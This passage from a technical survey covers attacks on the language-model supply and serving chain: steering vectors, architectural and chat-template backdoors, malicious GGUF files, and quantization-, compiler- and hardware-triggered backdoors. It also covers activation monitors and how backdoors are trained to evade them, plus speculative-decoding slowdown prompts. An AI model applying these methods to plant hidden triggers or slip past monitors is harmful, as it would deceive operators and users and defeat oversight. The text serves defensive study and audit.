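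Removing the part of the vector that points along the refusal direction eliminated about 82% of the increase. This defence works because the defender knows which behaviour to protect. A vector that promotes a brand need not involve the refusal direction, so the same defence would probably miss it. Weaker refusals are also poor evidence of malice. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), untampered vectors also change how often attempts to bypass safety training succeed, especially in larger models, and make models refuse harmless requests more often.

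### Malicious logic in the computation graph

A model also needs a computation graph, which specifies the operations to perform on the weights and activations, and their order. An architectural backdoor is a small set of extra operations in this graph that detect a trigger in the input and then change the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the idea and showed that such a backdoor survives retraining, because retraining changes the weights but not the graph. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), the backdoor survives even if the owner resets all the weights and trains again on clean data.

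The first architectural backdoors were weak and recognised only checkerboard patterns in small image models. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, May 2025) described a much more dangerous kind for language models. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware, and no data should pass between the requests. The backdoor breaks this separation when a request in the batch contains the attacker's trigger. The attacker has to alter the model's graph before the server loads it, but after that needs only an ordinary user's access.

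In one version of the attack, the attacker receives another user's answer. In another, the attacker replaces that answer. Both work by copying numbers between places in the batch, so they succeed whenever the trigger fires, and the researchers ran no experiments to measure them. The third version steers the other user's activations, which is less certain to work. They tested it on Gemma 2B, Qwen2-VL 2B and Apertus 8B, with 100 texts for each goal:

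| Goal of the steering | Success at the best layers | Same output from the unmodified models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt in the answer | 93–100% | 5–8% |
| Refuse the request | 100% | 0–29% |
| Threaten to report the user | 99–100% | 0–2% |

Results varied greatly by layer, and for Gemma the threat appeared in only 3% of answers at the least effective layers. This variation offers little protection, since an attacker can test every layer in advance and use the most effective one. If an answer repeats the prompt, an attacker who can read the answer also learns what the user asked. The attacker can't choose who shares a batch, so the method suits indiscriminate attacks such as phishing better than attacks on a particular person.

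Küchler and colleagues propose checking the graph before deployment. Their program labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation. If every number in a user's output depends only on that user's input, the program has proved that the graph keeps users' data separate. They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, and no file took more than 30 minutes. It proved 361 files safe, found leaks between users in 269, and reached neither verdict on the remaining 1,050. The program requires fixed-size arrays and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many models don't meet these requirements.

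The 269 leaks were unintended and came from a quantization step that sets its rounding scale from the largest and smallest numbers in the batch, so one user's input slightly changes how the server rounds other users' numbers. The leaks would probably be hard to exploit, but they add to the nondeterminism that can hide tampering.

A successful check covers only the input sizes tested, so a backdoor that activates at another size could go undetected. The proof also assumes that the server's compiler and batching software have not been tampered with. An operator can mix up customers' answers by altering that software, without changing the graph.

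### Chat templates with a trigger

An attacker who can't alter the graph can add instructions to the text the model receives. The xAI employee did this by editing Grok's prompt, which required access to the company's systems. A poisoned chat template has a similar effect, but an attacker can supply it inside a model file without such access.

In the attack that Fogel and colleagues published in February 2026, the altered template produces the same text as the genuine one unless the conversation contains a trigger. No test of the model's answers can therefore reveal the backdoor unless the test includes the trigger. When the trigger is present, the template inserts the attacker's instruction before the operator's system prompt, where models are trained to give instructions the most authority. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, such as a request to answer precisely, so users activate the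 backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 90% of factual questions correctly on average without the backdoor, and 15% with both the altered template and the trigger. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

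In a second test, the inserted instruction was to include a link of the attacker's choosing. The models did so in about 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the page's code and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests for three models on four inference engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected because every engine applies the template before the model runs.

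The attack also works on agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the backdoor made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's instruction in 61% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%. Qwen3-8B carried out the instruction in only 19% of triggered runs, but Fogel and colleagues don't count this as resistance. In many of the failed attacks, the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and in every successful one, it explicitly prioritized the inserted instruction in its reasoning.

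AgentDojo's defence against hostile instructions in emails and web pages made no measurable difference, because the altered chat template adds its instruction elsewhere. On another benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary task.

Unlike weights, templates are readable, so an operator can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. The comparison would also flag templates that companies customised for legitimate reasons, as many do. Hashing the whole file covers the template too, but volunteers make most GGUF files, so there is often no official hash to check against. Hugging Face's security scans gave no warning about the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging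 Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

### Poisoned templates in circulation

Attackers were using the method by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan on 26 November of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, so fewer people may have been affected.

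Three of the models responded to a trigger phrase with an instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other two carried a Windows remote-access trojan after the model data, in a part of the file that inference engines never read. At first nothing activated the trojan, but on the day of the scan, whoever controlled the account rewrote both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command to unpack and start it, hoping the user would run the command. A reviewer who had approved the earlier template would have missed this change.

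Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another distribution service, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify it because its hash matched that of a file already known to be malicious.

Fogel and colleagues had counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April, so at most about one in 36,000 contained an attack that the scan could recognise. The true rate may be higher, since attackers can disguise a template's logic from scanners that search for known patterns. In all five models, attackers used the template to get ordinary malware onto a computer. None of the models is known to have given subtly wrong answers, but such an attack would be much harder to notice.

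### Monitoring activations while the model runs

An operator can also look for signs of tampering inside the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor that measures how the activations change from one layer to the next. It learns the normal pattern from 200 clean examples, then combines each new request's deviations at all layers into a single score. If the score is too high, it blocks the request before the model writes anything. The monitor needs neither a clean copy of the model nor information about the trigger.

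Min and colleagues tested the monitor mainly on backdoors trained into the weights, in 56 combinations of model, task and attack. On average, fewer than 1% of attacks got past it on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The last two rates fall to 4.2% and 1.3% if one combination is excluded on each model because the backdoor also affected clean inputs. The monitor also blocked 12–16% of harmless requests, which most commercial services would find unacceptable. Attackers who knew how the monitor worked could train a backdoor to keep its score low. Under the strongest such training, one of three types of backdoor succeeded 76.5% of the time, and the other two 16.5% and 4%.

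None of these tests involved steering vectors, and the monitor may miss a vector that is always active. If the operator calibrates the monitor with the vector already loaded, the vector shifts the clean examples and all later requests in the same way, so the monitor treats the shift as normal. A vector that acts only on certain requests should be easier to detect, as long as the clean examples don't include such requests.

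The monitor has to run inside the server because it reads activations that customers never see. It can help an honest operator who has downloaded a bad component, but it can't protect customers from a dishonest operator, who can switch it off or run it on the unmodified model while sending customers answers from a steered one. Customers have to trust the operator's report that the monitor found nothing, unless attested code or other outside evidence shows that the monitor examined the computation that produced the answer.

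## Quantization, compilers and hardware that change what a model does

In most of the attacks below, an attacker prepares the weights so that a routine step by the operator triggers a change in the model's behaviour. That step may be converting the weights to a smaller number format, compiling the model or running it on a particular chip. Nobody adds a component after the operator downloads the model, so a monitor inside the server has none to look for.

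### Why rounding can act as a trigger

Quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. If the grid has step $s$, a weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

If quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and the original value can't be recovered from the rounded one. A real model has billions of weights, and each can vary within its own interval without changing the quantized model, so an enormous number of full-precision models share one quantized form.

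A model can behave very differently after quantization, which rounds its weights. Suppose a tiny model refuses a request whenever its first weight exceeds its second by at least 0.05. With weights of 0.34 and 0.26, the gap is 0.08 and the model refuses. After rounding to one decimal place, both weights are 0.3, the gap is zero and the model complies. Someone who tested only the full-precision version would see it refuse every time.

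Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove the general version of this. If a weight affects the output and its interval has nonzero width, moving the weight within that interval changes the full-precision model's output but leaves the quantized model unchanged. An attacker can therefore look for a well-behaved full-precision model that rounds to a harmful one.

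The attacker must be able to train and publish a model, and must guess which quantization formats people will use. They need no access to the victim's computer, because the victim or a volunteer quantizes the model.

### From image classifiers to language models

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the idea on four small image classifiers, with formats from 8 bits down to 4. One attack aimed to make the model classify images containing a small white square as a class the attacker chose. On ResNet18, this happened 11% of the time at full precision and 99% of the time at 8 bits. A cruder attack reduced the model's accuracy from 93% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

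Adding random noise to the weights did not remove the backdoor, but retraining the whole model on a small set of clean data did. Retraining only the last layer did not undo the damage from the cruder attack. Hong and colleagues point out that someone with the data and hardware to retrain a large model may have little reason to quantize a stranger's model.

Three years later, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They prepared each model to misbehave when quantized to any of three common formats: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits for most weights, and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. At full precision, an attacked StarCoder 3B looked more secure than the original, with 83% of its code free of the vulnerabilities they tested for, compared with 71%. After quantization, the attacked model's figure was between 3% and 7%.

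The tests covered only the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the attack targeted, so these percentages don't measure code security in general. The method also worked for other goals. An attacked Gemma 2B model mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers at full precision and in 66–75% once quantized. Another version refused 0.7% of harmless requests before quantization and 26–39% afterwards.

Some models were easier to attack because these formats set their step from the largest weight in each block. A model with many large weights therefore has wider intervals, which give the attacker more room to adjust the weights. Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder 1B. The gap in the share of secure code between its full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 percentage points, compared with 56 for StarCoder.

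Noise worked better here than it had on the image classifiers. Adding the right amount to Phi-2's weights before quantization raised the share of the 8-bit model's code that was secure from 19% to 98%, with no loss on a coding benchmark. A tenth of that amount raised it only to 33%, and ten times as much left the model barely able to code.

### GGUF files and contrastive training

The formats attacked in 2024 follow a fixed rule, so an attacker can work out each weight's interval exactly. The most popular GGUF formats, called k-quants, set their grid by minimising the rounding error over a whole block of weights. Changing one weight can therefore shift the grid for its neighbours, which gave reason to hope that the attack would be impractical.

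Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that approximate intervals are good enough for the attack. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models, using nine k-quant types from 2 to 6 bits. For each of three goals, they also prepared a single Llama model to misbehave in all nine. The model prepared to write insecure code wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision and 11–44% of the time when quantized. The advertising model mentioned McDonald's in 0.9% of answers at full precision and 24–86% when quantized. The third model refused 1.6% of harmless requests at full precision and 21–32% when quantized.

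They then tried to remove safety training from four small chat models. At full precision, one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, complied with 4% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original model. In a 4-bit format, it complied with 92%. Noise again restored secure code, but the right amount depended on the model. An amount that suited Qwen2.5 3B made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably worse, and the only known way to find the right amount is to try several.

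In January 2026, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, made the attack considerably stronger with contrastive training, which pushes the probabilities of good and bad answers further apart. They compared it with the 2024 method on Llama 3.2 3B, using LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4:

| Behaviour | Contrastive attack, full precision | Contrastive attack, quantized | 2024 attack, quantized | Untouched model, quantized |
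|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0% | 63–73% | 18–25% | 0–2% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 2.5% | 94–96% | 82–89% | 3–5% |
| Inserts an advertisement | 0% | 69–76% | 23–25% | 0.1% |

The figures for harmful requests are probably somewhat too high, because the test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. The attack also left a trace at full precision, where the attacked models scored about 3 to 4 points lower than the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Song and colleagues tested no defences and left open whether the method works on GGUF.

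### Formats the attacker did not foresee

The attacks on three formats and on nine succeeded because the attacker had prepared for each format. In August 2026, Dardini and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker guesses the format wrong. They planted a behaviour in two translation models, M2M100 (1.2 billion parameters) and NLLB (1.3 billion), that swapped "enemy" and "ally" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. When they prepared the attack for the format they then used, neither model swapped any of these terms at full precision. After quantization, M2M100 swapped 83% of them at 8 bits and 85% in NF4, while NLLB swapped 56% at 8 bits and 82% in NF4.

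They then prepared each model for 8 bits only and quantized it in other ways:

| Terms swapped | 8-bit (prepared for) | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| M2M100 | 86% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The last three formats all store a weight in 4 bits but place their grid points differently, so knowing how many bits a service uses is little help in predicting whether an attack will survive. Survival also depends on the model. NF4 preserved over half of the attack on NLLB but almost none of it on M2M100. Changing how the attacker prepared the weights raised the NF4 figure to 72% for NLLB but only to 7% for M2M100.

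Dardini and colleagues also planted a political slant in two models with about a billion parameters each. A slant prepared for 8 bits disappeared in NF4 in both models, and in the other two formats it disappeared in one and nearly disappeared in the other. All these results come from single runs on small models, and the military messages were synthetic, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. NLLB's 8-bit figure, for example, was 56% in one experiment and 84% in the other.

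Hong and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in 2021. An attack prepared for a format with a separate grid for each filter also worked when a whole layer shared one grid, but an attack prepared for a shared grid failed on separate grids. The GGUF study also tested its method, unchanged, on two other 4-bit formats, HQQ and GPTQ. The share of Qwen2.5 1.5B's code that was secure fell from 88% to 13% in HQQ and from 96% to 43% in GPTQ, but planted advertising appeared in only about 1% of answers in either format.

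An operator who picks an unusual format may therefore disable an attack by luck. Relying on this would be unwise, because a few formats account for most downloads and an attacker can prepare for all of them at once.

### What honest quantization does

Quantization also changes models that nobody has attacked. In the 2021 experiments, the accuracy of an untouched ResNet18 stayed at 93.6% at 8 bits but fell to 84.7% at 4 bits. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, fell from 92.6% to 66.8% at 4 bits. On a harder set of images it fell from 42% to 2%, and the sabotaged version scored 1.6%, so nobody could have distinguished the sabotage from ordinary rounding by accuracy at 4 bits.

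Newer methods lose much less. The untouched Llama 3.2 3B in the study by Song and colleagues scored 62.3% on MMLU at full precision, 62.2% at 8 bits and about 60% at 4 bits. Its safety hardly changed. It complied with 17 of 520 harmful requests at full precision, 25 at 8 bits, 21 in FP4 and 14 in NF4. Song and colleagues conclude that quantization alone can slightly weaken safety, but the NF4 version complied with fewer harmful requests than the full-precision model, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

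Honest losses usually grow as the format gets coarser and affect many abilities at once. Planted behaviour need not follow this pattern, as the results of Egashira and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B show. They prepared a separate model for each format:

| Format | Secure code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 100% | 66% |
| 6-bit | 19% | 65.5% |
| 5-bit | 18% | 65.3% |
| 4-bit | 20% | 64.6% |
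| 3-bit | 14% | 62.4% |
| 2-bit | 20% | 53.0% |

Rounding to 6 bits barely reduced the model's general knowledge, but four-fifths of the code it wrote was vulnerable. If rounding to a fine format greatly changes one behaviour and leaves the others intact, that is good evidence of tampering. An auditor would have more trouble detecting tampering at 2 bits, because rounding that coarsely makes the model worse at nearly everything.

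A provider that quantizes honestly but doesn't tell its customers still breaks its declaration, and detecting this from outside is a separate problem.

### Compilers that arm a backdoor

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. It merges operations and reorders additions to save time. The order makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

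In real models these differences are tiny. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers before and after compilation. The outputs always differed, but by less than one part in a million, and the predictions agreed on all 100 inputs tested in each setting. However, a network can magnify a tiny difference if a value is so close to a threshold that it falls below it before compilation and above it afterwards. The later layers then receive clearly different inputs.

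Chen and colleagues built such thresholds into six models and tested them with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware. The attacker's trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled models. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled models gave the same predictions as the originals, so both would pass an ordinary accuracy test.

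The attack requires the victim to compile the model and the attacker to get the trigger into an input. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the compiler or know exactly which one the victim uses, since the attack also worked on other combinations of compiler and hardware. Most of the experiments used image classifiers, but Chen and colleagues report that the method extends to language models.

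They also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31. These are inputs on which compilation changes the model's prediction without anyone having intended it. The finding is probably less serious than it sounds, because the search began with inputs where the model's two highest scores were nearly tied, and almost any disturbance can then change which is higher. It doesn't show that the 31 models contain usable backdoors.

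### The same weights on different chips

Different chips also add numbers in different orders, which can change the result slightly. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returns 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returns 0.99999905. An attacker can adjust a model so that one chosen input lies almost exactly on the border between two answers, and which answer the user gets then depends on the chip.

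They tried this with three image classifiers on five Nvidia platforms, choosing the input at random each time. The attack succeeded in more than 94% of attempts for every pair of platforms that computed differently, and the altered models typically kept 99.8% of their accuracy. In a harder version, one platform had to give the wrong answer while all the others gave the right one. This worked in 64–99% of attempts, depending on the model and chip.

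The method worked more than half the time with up to four target inputs in one model, but failed with larger sets. It is therefore well suited to getting one particular image past a filter, but not to degrading a service. It could also mislead an investigation, because an engineer who reruns the image on a development machine would see the correct answer.

Möller and colleagues tested several defences. A single step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Running inference at lower precision left 10% to 25% working. Changing the batch size had an unpredictable effect, disabling the backdoor on some combinations of model and chip but leaving it almost fully effective on others.

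The security company CertiK demonstrated the same kind of effect on a language model in November 2026. According to *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into the coding agent Codex, which had permission to run commands. Calculator opened when the model ran on a Mac, but the agent returned the greeting when the model ran on an A100. The weight files on the two machines had matching checksums, and the model's computation never looked up the device's name.

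The cause was how the machines handle extremely small numbers. CertiK had both machines double 4,096 values of about $\pm 7 \times 10^{-40}$. The A100 always gave the correct result, and the Mac always returned zero. CertiK prepared a version of Qwen2.5 14B in which this difference decides whether the model asks to run a command. Calculator is harmless, but an agent with the same permission could have run a harmful command instead.

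The two machines differed in both chips and low-level software, and CertiK's multiplication test could not show at which step the numbers became zero. Where this happened makes little difference to a user. Möller and colleagues used hardware from only one manufacturer to exclude such software differences, so the attack surface in practice is probably larger than the one they measured.

### Changing weights in memory

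Some hardware attacks alter the weights after the server has loaded them. On 29 October 2026, CNN published *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), which covers new research into the hardware that runs major AI models. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) identifies the researchers as the security company Eclypsium and describes two demonstrations on an Nvidia platform. In one, the researchers raised the probability that a model would predict a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

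Eclypsium changed the weights but not the procedure for computing with them. It says the attack takes less than a minute, that users don't notice it, and that other manufacturers' hardware is also vulnerable. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) adds that such changes could bypass a model's safeguards. According to 何, two independent hardware specialists endorsed the findings.

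How serious this is depends on the access an attacker needs first. 何 describes the tampering as remote but doesn't specify what access the attacker starts with. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this route. The attacker therefore presumably needs a way to write directly to the memory of the machine running the model. An ordinary chatbot user has no such access, though an intruder who has already compromised the server might.

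Another customer on the same machine may be able to alter a model through Rowhammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* exploits this fault. For a year, Nvidia's recommended defence was error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*).

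In August 2026, an attack called GPUThor defeated this protection on Nvidia workstation processors with GDDR6 memory. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that on one of them, the RTX A6000, the attack gained full administrative control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can replace the model, the template or the serving software, so they no longer need to flip particular bits in the weights. Large data-centre chips such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them.

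A checksum of the weights in memory would detect these changes, but a checksum of the file on disk would not. When quantization, a compiler or a chip triggers the harmful behavior, both checksums can match the values the operator expects, because the operator's own software produced the harmful version from the attacker's file.

### Testing the form that is deployed

An audit of the published full-precision weights can miss all of these attacks. Dardini and colleagues note that testing the quantized models would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments, and Egashira and colleagues urged model-sharing platforms to run such tests in 2024. An auditor should therefore test the model with the same number format, compiler and chips that the service will use, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. The tests should include any adapter the service adds, because a backdoor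 in an adapter can also survive quantization.

The same advice helps against accidental errors. The compiler bug that corrupted Claude's token selection in 2025 affected servers with Google's TPU chips, and a test on other hardware would have passed.

Testing the deployed form works well against the quantization attacks on language models because most of them change answers to ordinary requests. It works much less well against the compiler and chip attacks, which produce wrong answers only for a trigger or a chosen input that the auditor is unlikely to try. If 100 random inputs give matching predictions before and after compilation, an auditor can conclude only that the two versions probably disagree on fewer than about 3% of such inputs, and an attack can work with a far lower rate of disagreement.

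An operator can also change the weights slightly before deployment, by adding calibrated noise or training the model a little further. This can remove a backdoor even if nobody knows its trigger, and in several of the experiments it worked better than any passive defence. But the new weights no longer match the developer's published checksum, so the operator has to publish a new one, and customers have to trust that the operator changed nothing else.

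## Draft models and LoRA adapters loaded beside the main model

Besides the main model's weights, a server often holds in memory a draft model, which makes answers arrive faster, or LoRA adapters, which change what the answers contain. An operator may have downloaded either from a stranger, and a checksum of the main model covers neither. Their risks differ because the main model tests every token that a draft model proposes, whereas an adapter becomes part of the main model and nothing tests its contribution.

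### Why a bad draft model costs speed, not correctness

Speculative decoding depends on a rule for deciding which draft tokens to keep. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the main model gives to token $x$ at some point in the text, and $q(x)$ the probability that the draft model gives it. The server draws a token $x$ from $q$ and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

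If it rejects $x$, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\; p(y) - q(y))}.$$

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", with $p = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$. The draft model proposes "yes" 90% of the time, and the server accepts two-thirds of those proposals, so it outputs "yes" 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "no" 10% of the time, and the server always accepts it. The server therefore accepts 70% of proposals. It replaces the other 30% with "no", the only token to which the main model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. "No" therefore appears 10% + 30% = 40% of the time, and the output follows $p$ exactly.

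A token $x$ reaches the user as an accepted draft with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$ and as a replacement with probability $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. These probabilities add up to $p(x)$ for any $q$. Even a sabotaged draft model that proposed "no" every time would leave the output at 60% "yes" and 40% "no", though the server would accept 40% of drafts instead of 70%.

The acceptance rate equals one minus the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$ (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026, *Speedbumps*). In the example, the distance is 0.3, so the acceptance rate is 70%. A server usually drafts several tokens at once and discards everything after the first rejection. If it drafts five tokens, one pass of the main model yields about 2.9 tokens on average when each has a 70% chance of acceptance, and about 1.7 when each has a 40% chance. Each pass yields at least one token, because the main model always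 produces one of its own. A useless draft model therefore makes the service slightly slower than it would be without speculative decoding, because drafting takes time.

All of this assumes that the server runs the acceptance step correctly, computing $p$ with the declared model and drawing each draft token from the same $q$ it uses in the test. An operator who skipped the test and kept every draft token would be presenting the small model's output as the large model's.

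### Relaxed acceptance rules

Some methods give up the exact rule to gain speed. Medusa and Hydra, which attach small prediction heads to the main model instead of running a separate draft model, use "typical acceptance" when they sample. They keep any draft token that the main model considers probable enough. Jones and colleagues point out that this doesn't preserve the main model's distribution.

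In the example, if the server accepts every token with a probability of at least 0.3 under the main model, both "yes" and "no" pass. "Yes" then appears 90% of the time, the draft model's rate, instead of 60%. The server still rejects tokens that are unlikely under the main model, so a bad draft model couldn't insert arbitrary text. But it could determine which of two plausible answers appears, which may be all that matters for a yes-or-no question.

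Measurements that Jones and colleagues made for another purpose show this effect. They ran Vicuna-13B on 1,319 school maths problems with several decoding methods and no attack. At temperature 1, the four methods with the exact rule solved 19.9–20.4% of the problems, while Medusa solved 25.0% and Hydra 24.0%. Always choosing the most likely token solved about 26.5%. The relaxed rule seems to have pushed the output towards the most likely tokens, which helped on maths. The output distribution still differed from the one a customer would expect at that temperature.

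The claim that a draft model can't affect correctness holds only under the exact acceptance rule. A customer can't tell from a model's name which rule the provider uses, and an auditor who measures a deviation can't tell whether the provider has broken a promise unless the declared configuration names the rule.

### Prompts that slow the service down

In 2026 three groups showed that an attacker can make a draft model useless without modifying it. The attacker adds a short string of tokens to the prompt, chosen to make the draft model and the main model disagree more often. All three groups assumed that the attacker has copies of both models ("white-box" access) while preparing the string. After that, the attacker only has to get the string into a prompt. These prompts are meant to raise costs and reduce availability, so a proof of honest inference would not reveal them.

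Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Mistletoe*, prepared a separate string for each prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, prepared one string using maths problems and reused it. Jones and colleagues also reused one string per task, but they placed it inside a document, such as a news article, that an application feeds to the model, so the attacker never needs to use the service directly.

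| Study | What the attacker writes | Main models | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | The user's prompt | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 48–52% of the speed-up, averaged by task |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | The user's prompt | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3 models | 22–77% of tokens per second on maths |
| Jones and colleagues, October 2026 | A document the application reads | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 12–37% of the speed-up for Vicuna 13B, averaged by task |

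The *Mistletoe* timings are hard to accept. A pass that checks drafts takes at least as long as an ordinary pass, so the speed-up shouldn't exceed the number of tokens per pass. Yet for Medusa on maths problems, Sun and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.39 times with only 2.51 tokens per pass before the attack. After the attack, tokens per pass fell by 8% but the speed-up fell by 57%, so something other than rejected drafts must have affected the timings. The fall in tokens per pass, which was 27–29% across all their tests, is probably the better guide to the attack's effect.

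They also describe the attack as stealthy, but in the one setting where they examined its parts separately, the perplexity of the answers rose from 2.5 to 49.2. This means the answers became much harder for a language model to predict, and they would probably strike a reader as odd.

Wang and colleagues come closer to a hidden attack. With Qwen2.5 14B and a draft model of half a billion parameters, their string of tokens raised the average time per maths answer from 26 to 42 seconds, or 62%, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. A random string raised the time by 16%. The attack was less well hidden on other tasks. On programming problems the same attack string raised the time per answer by 142%, but the share of correct programs fell from 83% to 68%. Generation speed fell by only 30%, which accounts for a rise of about 44% in time, so the answers must also have become much longer.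 On news summaries the attack string ruined the output, and a standard overlap score fell from 0.204 to 0.043.

Jones and colleagues tested this trade-off by requiring the model's output to stay close to normal. For most of the attacks, this restored 70–93% of the lost accuracy but removed 66–95% of the effect on accepted drafts. Most of the slowdown apparently comes from making the main model write unusual text that the draft model fails to predict. The exception was an attack on a separate draft model that processes the prompt independently. It reduced the tokens per pass by 12–16% however strictly they preserved the output.

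The worst case was a summarisation task with EAGLE-3, a fast drafting method. Tokens per pass fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the main model had to run 3.2 times as often to produce the same number of tokens. With sampling instead of always taking the most likely token, some attacked runs were slower than decoding without drafts. The slowdown can't get much worse than that, and it depends on the attacker knowing the main model. Strings prepared for Vicuna 13B that worked by changing the main model's output lost most of their effect on Vicuna 7B.

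These experiments ran one request at a time. A busy commercial server processes many together and gains less from speculative decoding, so losing that gain would slow it less, though the wasted work could also delay other customers. Both groups suggest that operators monitor the acceptance rate, and Wang and colleagues propose switching speculation off when it drops sharply. Neither group tested this. Switching speculation off would limit the wasted work, but it would also slow the service, which is what the attacker wants.

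### What timing reveals

Speculative decoding leaked private information before anyone used it to slow down inference. The draft model guesses predictable text more accurately than difficult text, so a streamed answer arrives in longer and shorter bursts. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. Jones and colleagues cite Carlini and Nasr, who showed that an observer can learn about a user's query from this timing. They also cite Wei and colleagues, who used the pattern of accepted drafts to recognise particular queries and, when the drafts came from a store of existing text, to recover information about that store.

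These attacks breach confidentiality without tampering with anything, and the user still gets the right answer. A server could hide the pattern by sending text in equal pieces at a steady pace, but users would lose some of the speed gained from the drafts.

### How an adapter changes the model

A LoRA adapter changes the main model itself. Retraining a large weight matrix $W$ is expensive, so the adapter's author leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The adapted model uses

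$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 16. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it contains about 131,000, less than 1% as many, so people can share adapters as small files.

An operator can merge an adapter by computing $W'$ once and storing it in place of $W$. Alternatively, the server can keep $W$ unchanged and add $BAx$ to $Wx$ for an input $x$ when a request calls for that adapter. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Punica, which serves many adapters this way from one shared copy of the base model.

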